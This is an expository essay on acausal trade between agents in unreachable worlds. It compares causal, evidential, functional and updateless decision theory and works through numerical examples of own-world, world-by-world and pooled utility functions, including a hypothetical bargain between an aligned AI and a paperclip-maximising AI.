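# Utility functions for acausal trade across possible worlds

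## How trade without contact is supposed to work

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can neither affect nor contact each other. Each does something for the other's goals, at some expense to its own, because it predicts or infers that the other is doing the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The agents may be on planets too far apart for any signal to pass between them, in different quantum branches, or in histories that could have happened but did not. For such a trade to make sense, an agent needs a reason to think that its own conduct is correlated with its partner's, and it must want something the partner can supply. The literature explains the first condition through a game between two copies of one agent.

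### Two copies in two rooms

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent plays against her perfect psychological twin. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way.

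The argument for defecting is that the agent can't affect the twin's choice, and defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. But the twin reasons the same way, so both get only $1,000. The argument for cooperating is that the two are so alike that they will reach the same conclusion, so the only possible outcomes are $1 million each or $1,000 each.

Cooperation can be the better bet even if the two agents are not exactly alike. Suppose the agent thinks her partner will make the same choice she does with probability p. Her expected payoff is then p × $1,000,000 if she cooperates and (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she defects, so cooperation is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives this threshold. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take or leave a visible $1,000. She also gets an opaque box either way, which holds $1,000,000 only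 if a predictor foresaw that she would leave the $1,000. Lewis observed that a fellow prisoner plays the same role as the predictor, because the best way to predict someone is to watch a replica of her in the same predicament, and any other person in that predicament is a replica, though a poor one. Lewis would still defect, however close the likeness.

The argument can hold even when the players are far apart and want different things. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can gain 1 more unit for its own cause, or build a happy, inventive society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. In some unreachable place, another agent values art and interesting lives. Her world is already full of interesting things, but also full of misery that she could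 easily relieve. If each agent works toward what the other cares about, both achieve far more of what they themselves value. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, identifies two ingredients of this trade: diminishing returns to any one goal within a universe, and agents who care about what happens in other universes.

### Predicting the partner

One way to connect the two choices is for each agent to work out what the other will do and cooperate only if the other will. Simple simulation fails here because each agent's simulation of the other must include the other's simulation of it, and so on without end. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) uses this nesting in a game where two AI agents share a device that shows them a simulated round of the same game before they play. The simulated agents have such a device too, and watch a round one level further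 down. The agents at each level see the outcome of the round below before they choose, so the real agents choose last.

Proof avoids the regress. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code and then play one round. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection looks equally consistent. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, making P true. The system can prove this implication from the source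 code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P, and both programs find the proof they need to cooperate.

The two programs need not be identical. An older design cooperates only with an exact match of its own code, so two versions written in different notation defect against each other. FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic is sound. However, it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this weakness with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

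Agents in different worlds cannot show each other their source code. In the entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, each agent instead estimates how likely it is that a given sort of partner exists and would trade, and scales its favours accordingly. This demands a lot of the agent, and Oesterheld remarks that writers usually discuss trade by mutual modelling only for superintelligent AIs.

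### One's own choice as evidence

In the other route, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of agents who think as it does, and needs no model of its partner. Treutlein calls the version that spans a large universe evidential cooperation. Its older name, multiverse-wide superrationality, comes from Douglas Hofstadter's word "superrationality", which means cooperation among players who know that they reason alike.

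In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people each send in one letter. A "C" adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a "D" adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player gets $5 if everyone sends D and $38 if everyone sends C. If the players think alike enough, a player who sends C has good evidence that many others are doing the same. But in a variant, a postal worker with an excellent record tells each player that nearly all the others will send D. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about the others, so her reason to send C is gone. Trade that relies on predicting the partner requires knowledge of the partner, but that knowledge can remove the evidence that one's own choice would otherwise provide.

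Most agents in a large universe will resemble the chooser only faintly, but Oesterheld argues that their number makes up for this. If cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the chooser can expect ten million more cooperators. A more troubling worry is that one's choices correlate only with those of near copies, who share one's values and so have little to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents with almost any values can use the same decision procedure. This seems right as far as it goes, but he concedes that there is no agreed theory of how such correlations work. He also limits the potential trading partners to agents who find the argument persuasive, since an agent that cooperates because of it learns nothing about what the others will do.

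### Which decision theories agree

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. It rejects both routes because the agent cannot influence the partner's choice, or any simulation or proof behind it, and with that choice held fixed, the agent does better by defecting. In Lewis's words, a prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that nobody should therefore extend such cooperation to a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return.

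Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thinks the argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. He imagines a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which a double in the other half mirrors his every move. He cannot cause the double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that it does by throwing one himself. Leslie calls this quasi-causation and holds that it is as good as causation for getting things done. FairBot is a sharper example. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that when two FairBots are in separate rooms, it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects, so neither can treat its opponent's cooperation as a fixed fact to exploit.

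A causal agent can sometimes cooperate. If it learns today that somebody will copy it tonight, it has a causal reason to commit to cooperating now, because the copies will inherit the commitment. But that reason does not extend to agents elsewhere that are not descended from it.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. It accepts the second route directly, and the first so far as cooperating is evidence that a good predictor foresaw cooperation. Critics object with the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent apparently gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion that it already has or lacks. Defenders say that an agent who knows its own motives learns nothing more about the lesion from the act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the standard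 repairs also make the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma with a twin is the same problem, the agent also stops cooperating with its twin. Oesterheld thinks the cases differ, because a lesion acts on the choice from outside, whereas twins' choices correlate because they run the same reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory builds in that difference. The agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever something computes that function. The twin computes it, and an accurate predictor in effect does too, but the lesion does not. The theory therefore accepts both routes where the dependence is real, and it recommends smoking in the lesion case. When the agents are only partly alike, it gives the dependence less weight. *Functional Decision Theory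 in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two players whose decisions agree 80% of the time. With the twins' payoffs, cooperation would then be worth $800,000 on average and defection $201,000. The theory lacks a worked-out account of when one computation depends on another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) finds that choosing a policy instead of a single act does not by itself make twins cooperate. The agent must also treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, and there is not yet a formal theory of such "logical causality". The wider dispute is over how to judge a decision theory. According to the review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of choice by how well its followers fare, a standard that a causal theorist has no reason to accept.

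Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, evaluates an agent's policy from before the agent has observed anything. According to the summary in the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions across a probability distribution over whole histories of the world. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100; on heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, causal and evidential agents keep their money, though LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand, when the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. The updateless agent pays. If the players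 are correlated, it also ignores the postal worker's discouraging news, so it can accept both routes even after learning things that would stop an evidential agent.

### What counts as another world

The literature uses "world" for several different things. The least exotic is a distant region of our own universe. Oesterheld reports that many cosmologists believe space is infinite, and if it is, there are civilisations that no signal from ours can reach. In cyclic models, where the universe expands and collapses repeatedly, they exist in other eras, and under eternal inflation they exist in separate universes with other physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every measurement leaves branches with different outcomes that no longer interact. Oesterheld cites tentative polls that put physicists' support for this interpretation anywhere between 10% and 50%.

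A more speculative view is that every possible world, or every mathematical structure, exists in the same way as ours. This would make trading partners plentiful, but it might also remove the reason to help them. If everything happens somewhere regardless of what anyone does, no act seems better than another.

Finally, some worlds are merely possible, such as the one in which the coin landed heads, and contain no one to trade with. An updateless agent may still accept a loss to produce benefits there, because it evaluates its policy as if it did not yet know which history was real. The blog series *Acausal trade* deliberately excludes such deals. Its basic model puts agents in sealed rooms, each occupied with some probability, and an agent has no obligation to serve goals it might have had if things had gone differently. The series warns that including such obligations could radically change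 the nature of the trade.

### One coin flip and three curves

The gains from trade depend on how much an agent values additional resources, whichever sort of world is involved. A utility function u assigns a number to each amount, and on the standard theory a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak introduces attitudes to risk with a choice between $50 for sure and a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing. Both options yield $50 on average, so on the standard theory the agent's preference between them depends only on the shape of u.

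| Shape of u | Example | Utility of $50 | Expected utility of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: each extra dollar adds less | √x | 7.07 | 5 | the sure $50 |
| Linear: each adds the same | x | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| Convex: each adds more | x² | 2,500 | 5,000 | the flip |

The concave agent is risk-averse, the linear agent risk-neutral, and the convex agent variance-seeking, meaning that it prefers the wider spread of outcomes.

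Buchak objects that the concave curve treats two different motives as one. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending with nothing. Both take the sure $50, so the standard theory must give both a concave u, although only Alice's money loses value as it accumulates. Bob's concern is with the gamble as a whole, and the curve can't always represent that concern. Buchak cites a theorem of Matthew Rabin's about someone who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If curvature explains the refusal, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

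The two motives, diminishing value and attitude to risk, differ even more when goods are divided between worlds. If two worlds both exist and one receives 100 units while the other receives none, nobody has gambled. Diminishing value can still count against the split, since the hundredth unit may do less good than the first would have done in the other world. An attitude to risk as such matters only if there is some uncertainty, for instance about which of the two worlds one inhabits.

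### What a partner could supply

Agents that care about other worlds may still have nothing to gain from trade. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Each values their product in both universes. If the queen turns a ton of her steel into staples and the king turns a ton of his into paperclips, the totals stay the same. They gain nothing because returns are linear and neither universe is better suited to making either product.

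An agent that cares only about its own world is in an even worse position to trade, because it makes its sacrifice in that world while its partner's help goes to another. Oesterheld's extreme example is the Namuhs, a species in an unreachable part of the multiverse who reason very well about decision theory but care only about Namuhs. No Namuh could exist in our universe, so nothing we do here can benefit them, and they would have no motive to trade however closely their choices correlated with ours. For trade to be worthwhile, an agent's utility function must count what happens in worlds it will never see. It could value the resources its counterparts hold in each world separately, or only the total across all worlds.

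## What the utility function counts: one world, each world, or the total

These two possibilities, together with the agent that cares only about its own world, give three definitions of utility. Let x_w be the resources that the agent or its counterpart holds in world w. A counterpart is an agent in another world with the same values. The weight m_w is how much world w counts. It may be a probability, a physical measure or a degree of concern, and the weights sum to 1. The definitions differ in where they apply the curve u.

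| Definition | Formula | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Own-world utility | u(x_here) | Apply u to the resources in the agent's own world and ignore the rest |
| World-by-world utility | Σ m_w u(x_w) | Apply u to each world's resources, then add the results |
| Pooled utility | u(Σ m_w x_w) | Add the resources across worlds, then apply u to the total |

Suppose there are two worlds, each with weight ½, and the agent's side holds 100 units in one and nothing in the other. With u = √x, world-by-world utility is ½√100 + ½√0 = 5. Pooled utility is √(½ × 100 + ½ × 0) = √50, or about 7.07. Own-world utility is 10 in the rich world and 0 in the empty one. If each world held 50 units instead, all three definitions would give the same utility, as shown in the last column below.

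| u | Own-world (rich / empty) | World-by-world | Pooled | 50 units in each world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 10 / 0 | 5 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| x (linear) | 100 / 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| x² (convex) | 10,000 / 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The own-world agent in the rich world would refuse to share, whatever the shape of its utility curve, because it would lose half of what it counts. A world-by-world agent would gain from an even split if its curve is concave and lose if it is convex. The pooled agent is indifferent in every row.

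Before an own-world agent learns which world it is in, its expected utility is the average of the two cases. With the square-root curve, this average is 5, the same as world-by-world utility. The two formulas always agree at this stage if the weights are the agent's chances of being in each world. They differ once the agent learns which world it is in, because an own-world agent then stops counting the other world, while a world-by-world agent still counts both.

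### Why the curve makes no difference to a known total

The pooled agent's indifference follows from how it ranks options in general. Suppose the agent knows which worlds there are, what weight each has, and what each option would yield in each world. Then every option a has a definite total, T(a) = Σ m_w x_w(a). Since u is increasing, u(T(a)) is greater than u(T(b)) exactly when T(a) is greater than T(b). So the agent ranks its options by T, as does any other pooled agent with the same weights, whether its utility function is concave or convex. Curvature affects how an agent compares a sure amount with a gamble, so it makes no difference here, where the total for each option is certain.

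The worlds may also be possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. Σ m_w x_w is then the expected amount of resources, so every agent that applies u to this total is risk-neutral about resources. In the earlier choice between $50 for sure and a coin flip for $100 or nothing, the two results of the flip become worlds of weight ½, and the total is 50 for either option. The square-root agent, who took the sure $50 when u applied to each outcome separately, is now indifferent, and so is the agent with the convex curve.

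The LessWrong post *Even if we lose, we win* supposes that humanity has a 10% chance of building an AI that shares human values, and that in the other 90% of worlds it builds one that wants only paperclips. If the two kinds of AI trade across worlds, every world becomes one-tenth utopia, instead of one world in ten becoming a complete utopia. A reader objected that the amount of utopia is "exactly conserved". The author agreed, but did not want to maximise the total across all worlds, and compared the trade to insurance. The reader was counting that total, while the author had a concave utility function for each world.

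The proof also qualifies a remark in another LessWrong post, *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, which suggests that a convex agent could gain from trade if its utility covered the summed resources of its counterparts in all universes. That is right, but convexity makes no difference, because a concave or linear agent that also values the summed resources would accept the same trades, those that raise the total. Moving the same goods between equally weighted worlds does not raise it.

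The curve matters again if the agent is uncertain about the total, for example because it doesn't know how many worlds there are or whether an invention all its counterparts are trying can work anywhere. It also matters if the agent wants more than one thing. Suppose an agent pools gardens and libraries separately, its utility is √G + √L, and the weighted totals are 100 gardens and 25 libraries. One more library is worth about twice as much to it as one more garden. If its utility were G² + L², one more garden would be worth about four times as much as one more library, so it would trade in the opposite direction, even though it knows the totals exactly in both cases. The proof therefore holds for an agent with a single pooled good, the case the formulas describe, and few real agents have values that simple.

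### Which values fit which formula

Egoism is the clearest example of own-world utility. A person who wants a comfortable life for herself gets nothing from the comfort of a counterpart in another galaxy, however alike they are. The same is true of someone who cares about many people, but only those on her own planet.

Total utilitarianism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it, extends naturally to a weighted sum across worlds. If each unit of resources produces the same amount of welfare, u is linear, and world-by-world and pooled utility are identical. But additional resources often produce less and less welfare within a world, because the first units feed the hungry and later ones go to luxuries. A total utilitarian then has a concave world-by-world utility for resources, though her utility for welfare is still linear. She therefore cares how resources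 are spread across worlds, which is easy to miss if one confuses the two utilities.

An average utilitarian who averages over everyone in all worlds fits none of the three formulas, because she divides total welfare by the number of people. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) gives an example where she and the total utilitarian disagree. Ten billion people each have welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another adds n new people with welfare 1.5. The total utilitarian prefers to add the new people once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. The average utilitarian prefers to help the existing people however large n is, because that raises the average to 2, while adding people at 1.5 always leaves it below 1.5.

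This makes her hard to trade with. Suppose the only person anywhere has welfare 10, and a partner in another world creates a second person with welfare 8. The total rises from 10 to 18, but the average falls from 10 to 9. The series *Acausal trade* calls average-style utilities "almost un-tradable", because extra copies of the thing an agent wants can do harm, and it would be best if only one agent produced them. With total-style utilities, a partner only needs to make more of what the agent wants.

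Some people value only distinct lives, so that a second copy of the same life adds little or nothing. If enough worlds produce people, many later lives will duplicate earlier ones. This is roughly a concave pooled utility, because lives are added up across worlds before the returns diminish. The match is not exact, because a world's contribution depends on which lives it contains as well as how many. The series notes that diminishing returns of this kind change how an agent should treat uncertainty about the number of its partners. To an agent with a linear total, a 1% chance of a hundred partners, each supplying one unit, is worth as much as one certain partner. With a square-root curve, the chance is worth 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 and the certain partner is worth 1.

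### Separability, and facts nobody can observe

The average utilitarian also can't decide what to do in her own world without a view about how things are in other worlds. An agent's values are additively separable across worlds if its utility is a sum of terms, one for each world, each depending only on what happens in that world. World-by-world utility has this form. If the agent's options affect only its own world, the terms for all other worlds are the same under every option, so they cancel when it compares options.

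Tarsney and Thomas call a ranking of populations separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. This holds if the value of a population is Σ f(w), where f converts each person's welfare w into a contribution and the sum runs over everyone in the population. For total utilitarianism, f(w) = w. Critical-level utilitarianism uses f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Prioritarianism gives more weight to the badly off by making f concave.

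Average utilitarianism fails the test, as the example of the ten billion people shows. Suppose there is also a vast population elsewhere with an average welfare of 1. Adding n people at 1.5 now raises the overall average, and once n is above about 20 billion, it raises the average more than doubling everyone's welfare here would. The average utilitarian should then switch to adding people. But if the distant population has an average welfare of 3, new people at 1.5 lower the overall average, and she should help the existing people instead. Her choice therefore depends on the welfare of a distant population she cannot observe.

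Tarsney and Thomas prove a result that makes this less of a problem. As the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, where c is the average welfare of that population. They argue that the actual unaffected population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If so, the average utilitarian can reason as though her values were separable. But she still has to guess c, and in the example, guesses of 1 and 3 can lead to opposite acts. Their proofs also assume a finite number of people, which limits how far they apply to other worlds.

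Pooled utility passes the test in some choices and fails it in others. When the total is known, more resources here are always better, whatever the other worlds contain. But when the agent gambles on the total, the right choice can depend on holdings it can't inspect. Suppose a pooled agent with a square-root curve can add 50 units to the weighted total for certain, or take an even chance of adding 110. If its counterparts hold nothing, the sure gain is worth √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble ½√110 ≈ 5.24, so the agent should take the sure gain. If the total already stands at 10,000, the gamble is slightly better, at 100.27 against 100.25.

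Separability is also what makes trade across many worlds tractable. Treutlein assumes it in order to write the expected utility of an agent of type t, where a type covers both values and circumstances, as

EU_t = u_{t,t} + (n − 1) Σ_{t'} p(t' | t) u_{t',t}.

Here n is the number of agents, each in its own universe. The first term is what the agent does for its own values. In the second term, u_{t',t} is what an agent of type t' does for type t, and p(t' | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t'. When n is large, the second term is much larger than the first, so an agent can nearly ignore what it achieves for itself in its own universe. An own-world agent has only the first term. The simplification does not work for an agent that averages welfare over the whole multiverse, because the value of one agent's contribution then depends on all the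 others.

### Preferences over whole sets of histories

Some of these values cannot be reduced to a separate score for each world, so a decision theory that accommodates all of them needs a more general object. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* provides one. The post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as the *Timeline of decision theory* records.

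Dai treats the agent as an algorithm S, and each universe it might inhabit as a program that runs S as a subroutine. The programs P1, P2, P3, … have histories E1, E2, E3, …, which record everything that happens when each program runs. The agent's utility function assigns a number to the whole list ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. When the agent receives an input, it considers each possible output, forms a probability distribution over the lists of histories that would result, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a version for complete policies. Each policy f has the value EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), where E ranges over lists of histories and M(f, E) is the weight of E if the agent adopts f.

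Dai notes that if an agent's preferences about one program are independent of what happens in another, they reduce to a probability distribution over programs and a separate utility for each history, which is world-by-world utility. The general form also allows pooled totals and averages across worlds. It excludes very little, which is a strength but also a limitation, since the theory does not specify which of these utility functions an agent should have.

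Dai's model of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent starts with $100, shows how much that choice matters. A policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 on both. With Dai's linear utility, paying has an expected utility of 5,050 and refusing has 100, so the agent pays. Suppose u is instead the logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. A world-by-world agent then refuses even if it is updateless, because no gain on one side can make up for ending with nothing on the other. A pooled agent that also uses the logarithm compares log 5,050 with log 100 and pays.

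Dai says the agent can safely ignore any program that never calls it with the input in question and does not depend logically on its output. This claim also relies on separability. It is true for world-by-world utility, because such a program adds a constant, but false for an agent that averages across worlds. In the earlier example, the choice did not affect the distant population, but that population still determined which option was better.

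### Should other possible worlds count at all?

Dai proposes that the default list of programs should cover every mathematical structure, because we can't rule out that they all exist physically, and because we might care about the structures themselves whether or not they exist physically. Philosophers had already argued over whether it makes sense to care on such a scale, in a debate about David Lewis.

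*On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis 1986) defends modal realism, the thesis that our world is one of a great many equally real worlds. No causal or spatial relation connects these worlds, and whatever might have happened in ours does happen in one of the others (Bricker 2014, *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*). If a person could have acted differently, some counterpart of hers in another world does.

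Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, saw a moral difficulty in views like this, asking what is wrong with bringing about an evil in our world if it will occur in some other world anyway. Mark Heller turned the question into an argument against modal realism in 2003, using two cases that Cresswell (2005) sets out in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*. In the first, a child called Righty is drowning, and Roz, the only person who can row out to save her, obviously must do so. In the second, another child is also drowning, on a distant planet where only Lisa can make the rescue. Linked electrons in the two women's brains guarantee that exactly one of them will choose to save the child near her. Whatever Roz does, one child lives and one drowns, and Heller thinks she may no longer have a clear duty. He argues that modal realism puts all of us in the second case all the time.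 Since letting the child drown is plainly wrong, he concludes that modal realism must be false.

In terms of the formulas, Heller claims that the list of world-histories is the same whatever anyone does. If so, every utility function over the whole list, whether it scores each world separately or pools them, gives all acts the same score. Only a utility function that singles out the agent's own world can give different acts different scores.

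Lewis replies in this way. He holds that I want to have a certain property myself, and a counterpart's success does not satisfy that want. He writes of the suffering in other worlds, "They aren't your evils." It is also futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because its contents are not contingent. He concedes that the argument troubles a very pure utilitarian, who wants the most total good regardless of where it falls. His reply saves ordinary morality, but it does so by limiting an agent's concern to its own world, which leaves the agent with no reason to trade. Cresswell finds the reply a strange thing to say about morality. People who hear about poverty abroad sometimes answer that we are responsible only for our own, and that is a moral position which others reject.

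Cresswell defends the modal realist without appealing to self-concern. On the account of obligation he uses, a person ought to do something if some world open to her in which she does it is better than every open world in which she does not. This account compares individual worlds and does not add up their value. And if modal realism is an analysis of possibility, then "my counterpart saves the child in another world" means only "I might have saved the child", which is a reason to blame me for not doing it. Cresswell argues that Heller mistakenly treats other possible worlds as distant parts of the actual one. Cresswell allows that the moral consequences would follow if they were.

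That concession limits the defence here, because distant regions of space and quantum branches are usually supposed to be actual. For these, the question is whether good and bad acts cancel out. Heller's argument depends on counterparts who do the opposite of what Roz does, whereas the case for acausal trade depends on agents who do the same. A large universe may contain many of both, but nothing guarantees that they balance. Dai's agent also treats its output as determining what happens in every program that runs the same algorithm. Even if all mathematical structures exist, it tries to improve the parts that depend logically on its decision. Lewis would call it futile to want a necessary fact to be otherwise. Dai's proposal works only if a necessary fact can in some sense depend on a choice, and the theory of logical dependence it relies on is still missing.

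Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the modal realist's predicament. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, points out that Roz's choice is evidence about her counterpart's but has no effect on it. If the counterpart's act is held fixed, rowing out saves one more child, so a causal decision theorist, as Lewis was, has good reason to do it. An evidential decision theorist who cares about all worlds equally is indifferent between the two acts, because a rescue here is evidence of a drowning there. This is the same reasoning that supports cooperating with agents who choose alike, applied to counterparts who choose the opposite.

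### Describing an agent or designing one

None of this shows which utility function an agent ought to have. Defining one can mean either describing the preferences an agent already has or specifying the preferences of an agent yet to be built. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* says that utility functions "describe an agent's preferences", and on that reading a definition is wrong if the agent would choose otherwise. Dai takes the second approach, writing of an algorithm "coded with" the programs it cares about, and he treats the faithful translation of human preferences into that form as a major open problem. *Even if we lose, we win* also takes this approach, expressing the hope that any AI without human values will at least have a concave utility function, so that it will be willing to trade.

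A designer may pick whichever utility function makes trade easiest, but someone who wants to know what she herself should do needs one that represents her own values. A new formula merely restates her values if it never changes what she would choose. For example, if a pooled agent values one good and knows the total T each option would produce, replacing √T with T² changes none of her choices. Replacing own-world utility with pooled utility can change them. Suppose the options are 60 units here and none elsewhere, or 50 units here and 200 in another world of equal weight. The own-world agent takes the first and the pooled agent the second. If an agent who cared only about her own world switched to pooled utility, she would therefore get 10 fewer units there.

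A switch from own-world utility to the world-by-world formula is easier to justify. An own-world agent that does not yet know which world it will occupy already values policies by that formula, so it can commit then to a policy that serves both worlds. If it keeps to that policy after learning where it is, it has changed the standpoint from which it judges policies but not its utility curve. This does not justify switching to pooled utility, which would discard the attitude to risk that the curve represents.

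It also does not justify adopting goals that the agent never had. The series *Acausal trade* leaves such goals out of its model. It suggests that if agents did serve them, acausal trade could reduce to every agent maximising one universal utility function, fixed by a prior over all the values that might have existed. The agents would then act as a perfect bargain might have required, but they would no longer be trading, because they would all want the same thing.

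## Insurance between worlds for agents with diminishing returns

An agent with a concave world-by-world utility gains from an even spread of resources across worlds, but it can't move goods between them. It can instead trade with a partner who is rich in the worlds where it is poor. Each makes some of the other's goods in the worlds where it is rich, so both end up with a more even spread. *Even if we lose, we win* introduces this trade through a coin game.

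### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have $10 each, and each has a utility equal to the natural logarithm of their money. Alice gets another $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and Bob gets it if the coin lands tails. Each has an expected utility of ½ ln 20 + ½ ln 10 ≈ 2.65. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser $5, both finish with $15 however the coin lands, which gives each a utility of ln 15 ≈ 2.71. Without the agreement, the gamble is worth as much to each of them as having √(20 × 10) ≈ $14.14 for certain, so the agreement is worth about 86 cents to each.

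Together they have $30 with or without the agreement. They gain because $5 adds 0.41 to the loser's utility and takes only 0.29 from the winner's.

The natural time to agree is before the coin lands, because afterwards the winner does better by keeping the money. According to the post, players who know each other's source code can also cooperate afterwards, using the kind of proof FairBots use. But by then the loser has nothing to offer in return, so the winner will pay only if it still gives weight to the outcome that did not happen, as an updateless agent does.

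The payments need not be equal. In the post's example of an unfair deal, Alice pays $6 if she wins and Bob pays $4 if he wins. Alice would always end with $14, which is less than the $14.14 the gamble was already worth to her, so she can reject the deal without appealing to fairness. For a weighted coin, the post suggests that each player should always end with what they would have received on average. If Alice has a one in ten chance of winning, she ends with $11 and Bob with $19, and both do better than by gambling.

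### One-tenth of every world

The same reasoning applies to the post's main case, where an aligned AI (one that shares human values) controls 10% of worlds and a paperclip AI controls the rest. These worlds are quantum branches with different histories. With trade, each AI gives one-tenth of its world to what humans value and nine-tenths to paperclips.

The post gives the paperclip AI a logarithmic utility, but a party with that utility would accept any terms to avoid getting nothing in even one world. Alice and Bob don't have this problem because the loser still has $10. A square-root utility also avoids it. The table below uses the utility Σ m_w √x_w, where x_w is the share of world w that serves a party's goals.

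| | Aligned AI (10% of worlds) | Paperclip AI (90% of worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility without trade | 0.1 × √1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × √1 = 0.90 |
| Utility with every world divided 10 to 90 | √0.1 ≈ 0.32 | √0.9 ≈ 0.95 |
| Loss in its own worlds | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gain in its partner's worlds | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The aligned AI triples its utility. The paperclip AI gains only about 5%, because it already held most of the worlds and needed insurance less. Both would also gain from any other division that gives the aligned AI more than 1% of every world (since √0.01 = 0.10) and the paperclip AI more than 81%.

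The post concludes that humanity should still try to raise its chance of success, because its share of every world grows with that chance. The aligned AI also does better when more partners are willing to trade. Suppose half the paperclip AIs refuse. The remaining traders, including the aligned AI, hold 55% of the worlds, and the aligned AI's fair share of those is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. It gets a larger share of fewer worlds, and its utility is 0.55 × √0.18 ≈ 0.23, lower than the 0.32 it would get if everyone traded.

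### Why nothing is created

The reader who objected that the trade leaves the amount of utopia unchanged was right about the arithmetic. Before the trade, what humans value fills 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 of all worlds by weight. Afterwards it fills 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.10. Every world where humanity failed gains at the expense of the worlds where it succeeded, so in the reader's words, "even if we win we lose". A pooled agent with a square-root curve has a utility of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 both before and after the trade, and trading only brings the world-by-world agent up to the same figure.

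According to the post, the total might even fall, but the table's figures show that the trade could still be worth making. If each party wastes half of what it makes for the other, perhaps because it misjudges what the other wants, the aligned AI still gets 0.23 and the paperclip AI 0.92, both more than they had without trade. The paperclip AI would stop gaining only if the waste rose to about three-quarters. A pooled agent would lose from any waste.

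An own-world agent gains from the bargain only if it judges the policy in advance. Once an aligned AI of this kind learns that it controls its world, keeping the bargain lowers its utility from 1 to 0.32 and gives it nothing it values in return.

People disagree about whether human values are pooled or world-by-world. One commenter asked why a civilisation that had survived should use resources to save an Earth in another branch when it could recreate Earth at home using fewer. A pooled agent has no good reason to, because a flourishing Earth counts the same wherever it is, but a world-by-world agent has one, because its own world already has plenty of flourishing and the other would otherwise have none.

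### What the partners must be like

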